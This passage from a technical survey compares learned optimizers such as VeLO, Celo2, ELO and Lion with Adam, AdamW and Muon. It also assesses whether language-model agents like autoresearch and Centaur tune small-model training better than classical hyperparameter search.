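The largest test was an 8-billion-parameter language model trained on 160 billion tokens. VeLO was unstable even with weight decay, and after the same number of steps it had a higher loss than an untuned Adafactor, even though its batches were four times as large and it had therefore processed four times as much text. This was a single run. The training software prevented VeLO from sharing information between layers, but that can't fully explain the result, because VeLO matched a tuned Adafactor on a 300-million-parameter model under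 the same restriction. *Celo2* (2026), which introduces a later learned optimizer, also reports that VeLO's gains did not extend to language models with billions of parameters.

VeLO is also weak on long runs. On a network that predicts the energies of crystals, it reached a lower loss in 46,000 steps than the baseline did in 184,000. But when the planned run was 200,000 steps or longer, VeLO did worse than both the baseline and its own shorter runs. Kakao's large model would take over 300,000 steps at its batch size. Users can stay below 200,000 steps by combining the gradients of several batches into one step, which is equivalent to using larger batches. Researchers are still working on the underlying problem, most recently in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026).

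VeLO was also meta-trained only on runs that start from random weights. When it took over a model that Adam had partly trained, the loss jumped at once, so it is a poor fit for fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, a simulated four-legged robot trained with VeLO walked less well than one trained with Adam. When VeLO was used with another training method, the robot only learned to stand still.

### An independent test on four tasks

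In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues tested VeLO on four AlgoPerf tasks: predicting ad clicks, reconstructing medical scans, classifying photographs and predicting molecular properties. They compared it with Adam, NAdam, NAdamW and two forms of gradient descent with momentum, all with default settings.

One of their objections is to the claim that VeLO has no hyperparameters. VeLO must be given the planned number of steps, and a lower number makes it train faster but may leave it with a worse loss. The researchers declared either all the steps that fitted into the time limit or 75% of them. With 75%, VeLO reached the training loss target on the advertising task but missed the one on the molecule task. With all the steps, it missed the advertising target but reached the molecule target. A user who wanted VeLO to succeed on both tasks would have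 had to tune the declared number of steps.

The original VeLO paper acknowledges in its appendix that the number of training steps is a hyperparameter, so "no tuning" was an overstatement. Tuning this one number is still much easier than tuning the learning rate, weight decay and warmup together. Ordinary learning-rate schedules also need the number of steps, so VeLO is no worse here than AdamW with cosine decay.

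VeLO also failed to win consistently on quality. After a fixed number of steps, it had the lowest training loss only on the molecule task and the lowest validation loss only on the photographs. For speed, the researchers used AlgoPerf's method of scoring, in which an optimizer that is fastest on every task gets 1. These are the scores by elapsed time, leaving out the two momentum methods, which scored zero throughout:

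| Optimizer | Speed to training targets | Speed to validation targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| NAdamW | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| NAdam | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| VeLO, all steps declared | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| VeLO, 75% of steps declared | 0.16 | 0.74 |

Rezk and colleagues conclude that VeLO does not provide faster training. The first column supports that conclusion, but VeLO did best in the second. They attribute this to overfitting. The other optimizers fitted the training data so closely that they did worse on new data, and VeLO benefited from fitting it less well. The photograph task fits that explanation, since VeLO reached 72.9% validation accuracy and Adam 69.9%, but a run with tuned hyperparameters reached 77.5%. Overfitting is much less of a concern in language-model pretraining, where the model usually sees most text only once, so the training targets are the better guide for that use.

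The test was limited to four tasks, only two of which had appeared in the original AlgoPerf comparison. Its targets also favored hand-designed optimizers with learning-rate schedules. The researchers set each target at the best typical result after 75% of the allowed time or steps, which is about when Adam's schedule finished. VeLO makes much of its progress near the end of a run, and when set for the full length, it was still some way from the end at that point. Setting it for a shorter run removed this disadvantage, but it scored no better on the training targets. The lack of tuning, though, should have helped VeLO, which makes its defeats by a default Adam more convincing.

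A later comparison was more favorable to VeLO. *PyLO* (2025), which adapts learned optimizers to the PyTorch software, found VeLO competitive with Adam under a cosine schedule when training vision transformers for 150,000 steps. Together, the tests suggest that VeLO is roughly as good as a decent Adam setup on medium-sized models, far from the fourfold speedups on its own benchmark.

### How much training would repay 4,000 TPU-months?

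Meta-training is like a tuning cost that every later user shares. The case for a general-purpose optimizer is that small savings on many later runs will eventually exceed it. By the earlier formula, tuning pays off when its cost K is below F(1 − 1/s), where F is now all the later training that would otherwise use the old optimizer. A saving of 25% corresponds to a speedup of 4/3, so F must be at least four times K:

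F = 4,000/0.25 = 16,000 TPU-months

With VeLO, that training would take 12,000 TPU-months instead of 16,000, and the 4,000 saved would equal the compute used for meta-training. If the 25% refers to steps, it would take more training than this to recover that compute, because each VeLO step is slower. In the tests by Rezk and colleagues, a VeLO step took about 18% longer than a step of a hand-designed optimizer on the photograph task, 39% longer on the advertising task, and almost the same time on the other two.

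| Saving in steps | Extra time per step | Saving in chip time | Training needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | none | 25% | 16,000 TPU-months |
| 25% | 2% (the PaLM estimate) | 23.5% | 17,000 TPU-months |
| 25% | 18% | 11.5% | 34,800 TPU-months |
| 25% | 39% | none (4% slower) | never |

A threshold of 16,000 TPU-months is small for the largest models. The 6,144 chips that trained PaLM would reach it in 2.6 months. Those chips were also used much more efficiently than the ones that meta-trained VeLO, so the threshold would be even lower if it were measured in arithmetic operations instead of chip time. But VeLO did worse than the baselines on large language models, and training more of them can't recover the compute used for meta-training if VeLO needs more compute than the baselines.

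On the small models where VeLO works, 16,000 TPU-months is about 11.7 million one-hour runs on a single chip. VeLO saves more compute if it also replaces tuning. On VeLOdrome, one VeLO run always beat the best of 15 Adam runs with different learning rates. If each run takes an hour on one chip, a team that would otherwise make all 15 Adam runs saves about 14 chip-hours per task, and about 209,000 such tasks would save as much compute as the meta-training used. A company of Google's size, or all the users of a free tool combined, could plausibly run that many.

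Google has already done the 4,000 TPU-months of meta-training and published VeLO's weights, so a user today only needs to know whether VeLO works well on their model. The break-even calculation matters for anyone deciding whether to meta-train a successor. A successor that took the same compute to meta-train, and saved 25% of the compute needed to train models with billions of parameters, could break even within a few large runs. But VeLO's method needs two complete training runs for every gradient estimate, so adding models of that size to the meta-training tasks would take far more compute.

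## Can learned optimizers be trained cheaply and still work on language models?

VeLO learned both the direction and the size of every update, and even after 4,000 TPU-months of meta-training it did poorly on large language models. Researchers later simplified the problem by learning only the direction, setting the overall size of the update with a formula, and leaving the learning rate to the user. One of the resulting optimizers, Celo2, needed 4.5 GPU-hours of meta-training and beat AdamW on language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. However, its learned part has so far added almost nothing compared with Muon.

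### Handling wider networks and separating the schedule

An optimizer trained on narrow networks tends to take steps that are too large for wide ones, for the same reason that AdamW needs a lower learning rate as width grows. In *µLO*, Thérien, Joseph and colleagues (2026) applied the μP rules to learned optimizers, mainly by dividing each hidden layer's update by the number of inputs to that layer. They used 100 GPU-hours to meta-train on simple image classifiers with widths of 128 to 1,024, then tested the result on networks up to 8,192 wide. Without μP, the same learned optimizers diverged or stopped improving on wide networks.

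Thérien and colleagues ranked six optimizers by training loss on the widest versions of five tasks, one of them a language model. The two learned optimizers with μP had average ranks of 1.6 and 2.0, compared with 2.6 for Adam with μP and 3.8 for AdamW. AdamW was at a disadvantage because it kept the settings tuned at a width of 1,024, so Adam with μP is the fairer baseline.

Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) split the optimizer into two parts in *Celo*. A tiny network computes each parameter's update, and an LSTM produces one number per step that scales all the updates, like a learning-rate schedule. They meta-trained the tiny network first, froze it, and then meta-trained the LSTM. The meta-training took less than 24 hours on one GPU.

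On 17 small tasks, Celo reached the final loss of a tuned Adam 1.86 times as fast, counted in steps. Moudgil and colleagues also divided Adam's final loss by that of each version of Celo, so a score above 1 means a lower loss than Adam's:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full Celo | 1.20 |
| Adam's update with a learned schedule | 1.06 |
| Learned update without a schedule | 0.99 |
| Both parts meta-trained together | 0.89 |

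The learned update alone was only about as good as tuned Adam, and most of the gain appeared when the schedule was added. But the transformer language models in this test were at most 32 units wide. *Celo2* reports that Celo fails on large tasks and attributes this to the learned schedule.

### How Celo2 computes an update

Celo2 drops the learned schedule. Each step works as follows:

1. For every parameter, the software keeps three running averages of the gradient, with short, medium and long memories, and one of the squared gradient. It also keeps averages of the squared gradient for each row and column of a weight matrix.
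2. A network with two hidden layers of eight units takes these values, the current gradient and the weight itself, and outputs a proposed update for that parameter.
3. For weight matrices, the software orthogonalizes the proposed updates with the same Newton–Schulz iteration as Muon.
4. It divides the updates by their root-mean-square size, so that a typical entry is about 1.
5. It multiplies the result by the user's learning rate and applies weight decay as AdamW does.

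A simpler version, Celo2-base, skips step 3. Suppose its network outputs 0.003 and −0.004 for two weights. Their root-mean-square size is 0.0035, and dividing by it gives normalized updates of 0.85 and −1.13. If the outputs were 100 times as large in a bigger model, the normalized updates would be the same. The updates can still go in a bad direction, but unfamiliar inputs can't make them enormous.

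The four meta-training tasks were to classify handwritten digits, clothing, house numbers and small photographs, all shrunk to 8×8 pixels. Each run lasted 100 to 2,000 steps. The segmented method of Vicol and colleagues made it possible to update the optimizer every 50 steps instead of once per run. To get more variety from the four tasks, the software rescaled each model's weights by a random factor between 0.001 and 1,000. It compensated for this inside the model, so the starting predictions stayed the same but an update of a given size had a very different effect.

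VeLO's 4,000 TPU-months are about 2.9 million chip-hours, some 650,000 times as many as Celo2's 4.5, although the chips differ. The 4.5 hours cover only one meta-training run, however. The researchers also compared different designs by their loss on a 30-million-parameter language model, retuning the learning rate for each:

| Version of Celo2-base | Loss |
|---|---|
| Standard | 3.812 |
| 32 units per layer instead of 8 | 3.869 |
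| No normalization of the output | 3.961 |
| 4 units per layer instead of 8 | 4.128 |
| No random rescaling of weights | 4.417 |

Celo2 was meta-trained only on images, but language-model results guided its design. The differences between designs were large, though a bigger network did not help. Normalization helped only when it was also used during meta-training. Adding it afterward gave a loss of 3.992, slightly worse than leaving it out.

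### Tests up to 1.3 billion parameters

*Celo2* reports that its optimizer outperformed AdamW and VeLO in pretraining language models with 30 million, 124 million and 1.3 billion parameters. On a vision transformer, Celo2 reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps. That run lasted 50,000 steps, 25 times as long as any in Celo2's meta-training. In three Atari games, Celo2 roughly matched a tuned AdamW, while VeLO got stuck at much lower scores.

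The two smaller language models were trained on 20 tokens per parameter, but limited compute restricted the largest to 10, a Chinchilla ratio of 0.5. It trained for only around 12,400 steps, with a batch size of about a million tokens. The test shows that Celo2 stays stable on a much larger model, but not that it works in the long runs typical of commercial models.

Users also have to tune Celo2, which VeLO was meant to make unnecessary. The researchers tried seven learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.001, along with three weight decays. These were the learning rates they used for the final comparisons:

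| Model | Celo2 | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million parameters | 0.000464 | 0.01976 |
| 124 million | 0.0002 | 0.0048 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.00002 | 0.0002 |

Celo2's learning rate fell by a factor of 23 from the smallest model to the largest, so a user can't just copy it from a small model. The AdamW rates came from earlier work with larger searches, which should have made AdamW a strong baseline, but its rate for the largest model looks low. The best rates Wen and colleagues found for a 520-million-parameter model were generally at least 20 times as high, and the difference in model size probably doesn't justify so large a gap. Celo2's lead over AdamW at 1.3 billion parameters may therefore be exaggerated.

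Celo2 takes about 1.3 times as long to run as Adam because of the orthogonalization, while Celo2-base takes the same time as Adam. By the earlier estimate of 5n/B, orthogonalization should add only about 1% to the arithmetic for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, so better software could probably remove most of the extra time in large runs. Memory use is harder to reduce. The weights and running averages together take about five times as much memory as the weights alone, compared with three times for Adam. For 1.3 billion parameters stored as 32-bit numbers, that is about 26 gigabytes instead of 16.

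### What the learned part adds to Muon

The most informative test compares Celo2 with Muon on the 124-million-parameter model. One version of Celo2 multiplied its updates by 0.2, as Moonshot AI's version of Muon does. The two optimizers then differed only in what they orthogonalized, which was a running average of the gradient for Muon and the output of the learned network for Celo2. Adam handled the embeddings in both cases. These were the final losses:

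| Optimizer | Loss |
|---|---|
| Celo2 with updates multiplied by 0.2 | 3.35588 |
| Muon | 3.35636 |
| Standard Celo2 | 3.36785 |

The learned network lowered the loss by 0.0005, equivalent to about 0.3% of compute by the usual conversion. Standard Celo2 did worse than Muon by the equivalent of about 7% of compute. Both versions of Celo2 were ahead for most of the run, but a lead before the learning rate has finished falling often doesn't last.

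At this size, Muon gets nearly all of the benefit without a learned network. Other tests also show that hand-designed methods contribute to Celo2's performance. Adding orthogonalization to Celo2-base after meta-training improved its results on the 124-million-parameter model, and including it from the start helped more. Using Adam for parameters outside the weight matrices improved the results further.

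The learned network has some value by itself, since it clearly beat Adam's formula in the Celo tests when both had a learned schedule. The network and orthogonalization may correct some of the same weaknesses in Adam, in which case the network would add little once orthogonalization is in place.

### Meta-training on longer runs

*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) keeps Celo2's design but changes how it is meta-trained. Ordinary meta-training starts every run from random weights, so it keeps repeating the early steps, which the optimizer soon handles well. The paper's method, ELO, saves the state of a run at its lowest loss and starts 80% of later runs from a saved state. A resumed run can be saved and resumed again, so meta-training reaches much later steps. When 90% of runs started from a saved state, some got past step 91,000, although each ran for at most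 2,000 steps at a time.

An optimizer that is still learning makes errors that build up over such long runs, which at first made meta-training unstable. ELO therefore begins by imitating a hand-designed "expert" optimizer. At each step, both optimizers propose new weights, and the software mixes them:

new weights = (1 − α) × expert's proposal + α × learned optimizer's proposal

As α rises from 0 to 1 during meta-training, the goal shifts from copying the expert's updates to lowering the model's loss, so the learned optimizer can eventually do better than its expert. Muon was the best expert for Celo2.

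Meta-training Celo2 with ELO took 6.4 hours on one Nvidia H100, compared with 5.2 hours without it. The ELO-trained version beat the original and a tuned AdamW on all the language and image models tested. A vision transformer trained with it reached 76.4% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 74.0% with AdamW. Language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters also reached a lower loss with it than with Muon.

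At 1.3 billion parameters, Muon had the lowest loss. The researchers acknowledge that their optimizers carry over to other model sizes less well than strong hand-designed ones. This run was short too, at about 10 billion tokens, or 0.4 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount. The researchers chose every optimizer's weight decay on the 124-million-parameter model. Qiu and colleagues found that Muon needs less weight decay as models get wider, so Muon's result might also have improved with a lower setting.

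### Recombining past gradients

Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026), in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, let a network choose how much weight to give gradients from different times. The update is

−(α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + α₃g₃ + …)

where g₁ is the latest gradient and the others are averages over older, progressively longer periods. Six such averages can cover 63 steps. For each group of up to 256 parameters, a network with about 37,000 weights chooses the coefficients α. Meta-training took 0.87 GPU-hours on four models with fewer than 9,000 parameters each.

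On BERT-Tiny, a 4.4-million-parameter language model that learns to fill in missing words, the method reached a loss of 3.46, compared with 3.64 for Adam with a tuned learning rate. On a small GPT model, the method reached 4.28 and Adam 4.27, while an untuned VeLO did better than both at 4.23. Adam's learning rate stayed constant in these tests, which made it a weaker baseline than usual. The method also relied on Adam to update the embeddings and output layer.

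The largest test was on BERT-Base, with 110 million parameters, where the new optimizer and Adam both ended at a loss of 7.410. This tie is weak evidence about the optimizer's quality because both runs had probably failed to learn much. BERT-Base's loss was about twice BERT-Tiny's, even though BERT-Base is about 25 times as large and was trained on the same data. The cause may be that Adam, which updated the embeddings and output layer in both runs, used a constant learning rate of 0.001 without warmup.

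Choi and colleagues also tested Celo2 at its published learning rate for the 30-million-parameter model. It did worse than untuned Adam on both small language models, with a loss of 5.16 against Adam's 3.78 on BERT-Tiny and 4.54 against 4.29 on the GPT model. A new learning-rate sweep might have closed the gap, but the result shows how much Celo2 depends on such tuning.

### Lion and automated program search

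Another way to automate optimizer design is to search for a formula instead of training a network. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, used this approach at Google to find Lion. They wrote AdamW as a short program and let an evolutionary search modify it:

1. Start with a population of 1,000 copies of AdamW.
2. Pick two programs at random and copy the better one.
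3. Insert, delete or change one line of the copy, using 45 common mathematical functions.
4. Train a small model with the new program for up to 20 minutes and record the result.
5. Add the new program to the population, remove the oldest one, and return to step 2.

Starting the search from AdamW was important, because even the best of two million random programs was much worse than AdamW. Each search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs but tested only about a tenth of them, because the software skipped programs that were equivalent to earlier ones. All the searches together took about 3,000 TPU-days on an older type of chip.

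As with learned optimizers, success on small tasks didn't guarantee success on large ones. Programs often kept improving on the small models while getting worse on a task about 500 times larger. The researchers therefore tested promising programs on larger models before choosing one, then removed unnecessary lines. The result was Lion:

u = sign(0.9m + 0.1g)

w ← w − η(u + λw)

m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

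The sign function keeps only the direction, so apart from weight decay, every weight moves by exactly η. The latest gradient counts ten times as much in the current step as in the running average m. If m is 0.02 and the new gradient g is −0.3, the sum in the first line is 0.018 − 0.030 = −0.012, and the weight goes up by η. But m only falls to 0.0168, so a single unusual gradient can reverse one step without reversing the running average. Lion needs less memory than AdamW because it doesn't store v.

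Chen and colleagues reported that Lion reduced compute by up to 5x in pretraining image classifiers, 2.3x in training image generators and 2x in training language models. They also acknowledged that Lion was not significantly better than AdamW on some large language and image-text data sets, and that its advantage shrank with small batches.

Gains on language models were much smaller in later tests against a well-tuned AdamW. Wen and colleagues found that optimizers that adjust each weight separately, as Lion does, had an average speedup of less than 1.2 times, measured in tokens. Those tests did not cover image models, where Chen and colleagues had reported the largest savings.

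Program search is also slow. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) notes that a GPU can easily test many versions of one neural network at once, because they all perform the same operations, but different programs are harder to run together. A more recent search, *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), also found updates based on signs, though it kept some of Adam's scaling. It tested each program for only 500 steps, so the optimizer it found may not suit long runs.

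### Use in practice

Google uses Lion commercially to train the model that predicts clicks on its search ads. But *Celo2* describes the practical adoption of learned optimizers as limited, and the ELO researchers write that hand-designed optimizers still dominate. None of the papers on μLO, Celo, Celo2, ELO or gradient recombination reports a commercial model trained with a learned optimizer. The largest language model in these papers has 1.3 billion parameters, well below the 8 billion in VeLO's largest test, which was unsuccessful.

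The compute for meta-training is no longer a serious obstacle. Celo2's meta-training took 4.5 GPU-hours, which a 1% saving would recover in a run of 450 GPU-hours. Beating Muon is harder, because developers have already used it on models with up to a trillion parameters and it needs less memory. Celo2 and ELO were meta-trained on only four tiny image tasks, so larger and more varied tasks might produce a better optimizer. The ELO researchers consider larger-scale meta-training crucial but did not have the compute to try it.

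## Do language-model agents tune training better than classical search?

Classical search programs such as TPE use only the settings and losses of past trials, and they search within ranges an engineer has chosen. A language-model agent is a language model that can edit files, run commands and react to the results. It can read the training code and error messages, and it can change things that nobody had listed as a hyperparameter. In the most direct comparison so far, which tuned the training of a small language model, agents did no better than good classical methods, and a combination of the two did best. The agents in that test used language models from early 2026, and newer ones are stronger.

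### Karpathy's autoresearch

The best-known tuning agent is autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. As Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, describes it, the agent may edit one file, which contains a small language model, its optimizer (Muon with AdamW) and the training loop. It then repeats four steps:

1. Change something in the file.
2. Train the model for five minutes on one GPU.
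3. Measure the loss on held-out text, in bits per byte.
4. Keep the change if the loss fell, and otherwise undo it.

Each experiment trains for a fixed time rather than a fixed number of steps, which allows about 12 experiments an hour. A change that slows each step therefore has to lower the loss enough to make up for running fewer steps.

Karpathy ran a private version on nanochat, his code for training small language models, which he had already tuned by hand. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Karpathy then applied them to a model with twice as many layers. According to his notes, *Leaderboard* (Karpathy, 2026), the elapsed time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on a set of benchmarks fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours on eight GPUs, a 1.12× speedup. Most of the saving seems to come from training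 on less text, since Karpathy cut the number of tokens per parameter by 8%.

*How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* explains that one of the agent's improvements fixed an omission in Karpathy's code, which normalized some of the values used in attention but had no multiplier to scale them back up. An ordinary hyperparameter search over settings such as learning rate and batch size could not have found this fix, because the multiplier was not in the search space.

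In the preceding weeks, people had cut the time for the same task by 4% with lower-precision arithmetic, 5% with a larger batch, and 27% with a better data set, according to the records in *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025). The agent's 20 changes together saved 11%.

The benchmark score is noisy. When Karpathy trained the previous record holder seven times with identical settings, three runs missed the target. But five runs with the agent's changes averaged well above the target, and their validation loss was slightly lower despite the shorter training, so the gain is probably real. In a second round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in a related project, and the training time fell to 1.65 hours. Some of the changes in that round were new pieces of network architecture.

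At this scale, the search saves compute overall only after many later runs. If each of the 700 trials took five minutes on one GPU, as in the public version, they used about 58 GPU-hours. Each later run saves about 1.8 GPU-hours, so it takes about 33 runs to save as much compute as the trials used, not counting the compute needed to run the agent.

### Nine methods on one small model

Some critics said that autoresearch had only rediscovered automated machine learning, which companies had used for years. Karpathy replied that the older methods were far weaker, because his agent could write any code, learn from earlier experiments and use the internet. But he had not directly compared his agent with those methods.

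*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared language-model agents with classical search on the autoresearch task, using a model of about 50 million parameters. Each method had 24 hours of training time on one GPU, in five-minute trials, and the researchers repeated every search three times. A program extracted 14 hyperparameters from the training code, including the number of layers, the batch size and several learning rates, and the researchers set their ranges. Most methods could change only these 14 values, but one type of agent could rewrite the whole training file.

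The default settings gave a loss of about 0.991 bits per byte. These are the averages of the best losses found, from lowest to highest:

| Method | Language model | Best loss | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur (hybrid) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 17% |
| Centaur (hybrid) | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9763 | 15% |
| TPE | none | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Agent editing code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 5% |
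| SMAC | none | 0.9778 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | none | 0.9785 | 16% |
| Agent editing code | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 | 12% |
| LLAMBO | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9862 | 48% |
| Random search | none | 0.9873 | 56% |
| Agent limited to 14 values | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9904 | 1% |

SMAC is a Bayesian method that predicts results with decision trees instead of a Gaussian process. CMA-ES and LLAMBO are described below.

Within the fixed search space, the classical methods clearly performed better. The agent limited to 14 values did worse than random search and barely improved on the default settings. Its changes from one trial to the next were about a seventh the size of TPE's, so it explored little of the space.

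The agents did much better when they could edit code. With Qwen, an open model with 27 billion parameters, the agent still trailed TPE, and classical methods found equally good settings about four times as fast. With Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest language model tested, the agent tied with TPE, because the gap of 0.0002 was well within the variation of 0.002 to 0.003 between repeats of the same search.

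The test did not count the time the language models spent working out their suggestions, which favored the agents. But they were also at a disadvantage because they had no tools and could not look anything up, whereas Karpathy's agent had internet access.

### Why running out of memory mattered

A deeper network or a larger batch needs more GPU memory, and a trial that exceeds the limit crashes. Memory use depends on several settings at once, so a search method has to learn which combinations are safe. Ferreira and colleagues recorded each crash as an extremely high loss, and TPE and CMA-ES soon avoided combinations that were likely to crash.

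LLAMBO did not tune training better than classical search. It is a form of Bayesian optimization in which a language model replaces the Gaussian process. The language model takes past trials as text and predicts the result of each candidate configuration, and a standard scoring rule then picks one to run. OptFormer, an earlier Google system, also predicted results from text, but it was trained on hundreds of thousands of past studies, while LLAMBO uses a general-purpose language model without further training. Nearly half of LLAMBO's trials ran out of memory, even though the prompt listed all the earlier crashes. A version that left failed trials out of the prompt ran out of memory in 61% of its trials, a higher share than for random search.

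Ferreira and colleagues conclude that avoiding such crashes matters more than trying varied settings. But the crashes wasted little time. Each took less than 30 seconds, and LLAMBO still completed about 258 trials per search, compared with about 282 for TPE. The high crash rate is probably a sign that the method isn't learning from past trials. If it can't learn which settings exhaust memory, it is also unlikely to learn which ones give a low loss. A low crash rate doesn't guarantee success either, as the agent that stayed close to the default settings shows.

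### How Centaur shares the search state

CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) keeps a running summary of where good settings lie. It draws each trial from a multivariate normal distribution:

x = m + σz, where z has mean 0 and covariance matrix C

Here m is the current best guess for the hyperparameters, σ is the overall step size, and C records which hyperparameters should change together. If the best recent trials combined higher learning rates with larger batches, C makes that combination more likely in later trials. CMA-ES repeatedly moves m toward the better results and adjusts σ and C.

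Centaur adds a language model to this loop. In 30% of trials, the language model receives the setting that CMA-ES proposes, along with m, σ, C, the five best trials and the 20 most recent ones. It can accept the proposal or replace it. CMA-ES updates its summary with the result in either case. The language model therefore doesn't have to reconstruct the state of the search from a long list of numbers, and its choices add some information about how transformers work to the CMA-ES search.

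In one trial, CMA-ES proposed processing 61 sequences at a time, with 133,143 tokens per batch and long-range attention in every layer. The language model changed these to 64 sequences, 131,072 tokens and short-range attention, which uses less memory. Powers of two suit GPU hardware, but CMA-ES has no access to that information. The trial gave the best loss of the search up to that point.

With Opus 4.6, Centaur's loss was 0.3% lower than TPE's, equivalent to about 6% of compute by the usual conversion. With the smaller language models, its lead over TPE was within the noise. With those models, the clearer benefit was that Centaur's results varied much less between repeats than those of CMA-ES alone.

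How the language model helped is less clear. In the one search analyzed in detail, it chose 32% of the trials and produced 25% of the improvements, so its suggestions were no better on average than those of CMA-ES. They may have helped indirectly by moving m, the mean of CMA-ES's search distribution, to a better region. Giving the language model more control increased the loss, which reached 0.9902 when Qwen3.5-27B chose 80% of the trials, much worse than with CMA-ES alone.

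### When there are only a few trials

A 24-hour search at five minutes per trial allows nearly 300 full runs, more than any developer could afford for a large model. Prior knowledge should matter more when there are only a few trials, because a classical method then has almost no results to learn from.

Huai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHPOBench*, tested this on 30 tasks taken from published research code. Each method saw the result of a baseline run and then had five tries, each with about 10% of the original training budget. Classical methods saw only the settings and scores, while agents also saw the logs. A final score of 0 matches the baseline, 1 matches the result reported by the original researchers, and a negative score is worse than the baseline:

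| Method | All 30 tasks | Four language-model tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.15 | −0.12 |
| BOHB variant | 0.02 | −0.24 |
| Random search | −0.03 | −0.29 |
| TPE | −0.11 | −0.22 |

Here the agents won easily, but the scoring favored them by counting the last of the five tries instead of the best. An agent can return to its best settings on the last try, while random search just draws new settings at random. Anyone using random search in practice would keep the best result. The agents' advantage is probably real but smaller than it appears in the table, and even the best agent gained little on the language-model tasks.

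Much of the advantage comes from knowledge the agents already had. When Huai and colleagues hid the results of its own attempts from Qwen3-32B, its score fell from 0.15 to 0.05, which was still higher than any classical method's score.

In *AutoLLMResearch*, Guo, Chawla and colleagues (2026) trained a language model specifically to choose settings. They collected the results of experiments that had taken over a million GPU-hours, so an agent could look up the outcome of any setting in seconds instead of running it. They first trained a 4-billion-parameter model to imitate successful searches, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for choosing good settings. They trained it on small experiments and tested it on larger ones, with up to 7 billion parameters or 20 billion tokens, allowing only one to five trials.

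Regret is scored here from 0 for the best known setting to 1 for the worst. The agent's average regret fell from 0.247 before training to 0.144 after imitation and 0.035 after both stages. In one test, the agent chose a learning rate for a 536-million-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens. Before its own training, the agent chose 0.0055, the highest available. Afterward it chose 0.00195, which gave a result 0.67% better.

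But the Step Law formula gives about 0.0016 for the same case, so a developer using it would have come close. Guo and colleagues compared their agent with random search, other learned search methods and prompted language models, but not with a scaling formula or μP, which developers of large models use in practice. Extrapolating from a small number of tasks, they also estimate that the agent would use 3.6 times less compute over 30 tasks than searching from scratch. An agent like this is more likely to be useful for choices without a good formula, such as the data mixture.

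### Choosing an architecture

An agent may gain more by changing the model than by tuning it. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) analyzed 10,469 experiments in which Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro designed systems to detect collisions in dashcam videos. The agents worked for 27 days with up to 16 GPUs. Besides setting the usual hyperparameters, they could choose among six pretrained networks for extracting video features and five for processing those features over time.

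Li reports that architecture explained 94% of the variance in performance and hyperparameters only 6%. Li grouped the runs by architecture and compared the differences between groups with the total variation. The result depends heavily on which runs are included. The 94% figure covers 838 runs completed after the last of four software bugs had been fixed, and it falls to 50% when every architecture contributes the same number of runs. Among the runs that used the best feature extractor, the choice of the second network explained only 3.5% of the variance. The finding therefore mostly reflects that one pretrained network, made for video, was much better than the others, which were made for still images.

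Li also compared the agents with random search. After 50 experiments, the agents' best average precision (a measure of detection accuracy) was 0.985, compared with 0.965 for random search. But Li counted the agents' experiments from after the last bug fix, when they already had weeks of results to draw on. One bug had caused 8,730 experiments to be scored on contaminated test data, and humans had to fix the bugs.

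The 94% figure is weak evidence about pretraining large language models, because most developers already use similar transformers. There are fewer very bad architectures to avoid, and more of the remaining variation comes from hyperparameters and data.

### AlphaEvolve and Gemini

Frontier developers seldom publish how much agents have sped up their own training, but Google DeepMind has. Its AlphaEvolve system, announced in May 2025, uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program, scores each version automatically and builds on the best ones. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that the system found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into blocks, which made one important piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster and reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%.

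The two figures imply that this code took only about a twentieth of the training time. The change makes the same calculations run faster, so it does not affect the loss and cannot lead to settings that fail at full size. It speeds up training by a factor of only about 1.01 in time, far below the factor of 1.1 to 1.4 in tokens that the best optimizers achieve over AdamW. However, this speedup was measured on a frontier model, and later runs can reuse the code.

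### Beyond tuning

Tuning is the easiest part of training research to automate, because each trial gives a clear score. In *NanoGPT-Bench*, a test based on months of human progress in training a small language model faster, coding agents mostly tuned hyperparameters and recovered only 9.3% of the human gains.

Some agents built on newer models also improve how they measure results. The AI company Prime Intellect ran about 100 autonomous attempts at a similar speed contest, and Anthropic's Fable and Opus 5 models led whether the company compared models by time, number of experiments or output. In 62 of the attempts, the agent measured the random variation between runs instead of relying on the figure in its instructions, which was slightly too large. Some agents also found that they could compare two recipes more precisely by giving both the same random seed. Classical search programs can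 estimate noise, but they can't redesign the experiment to reduce it.

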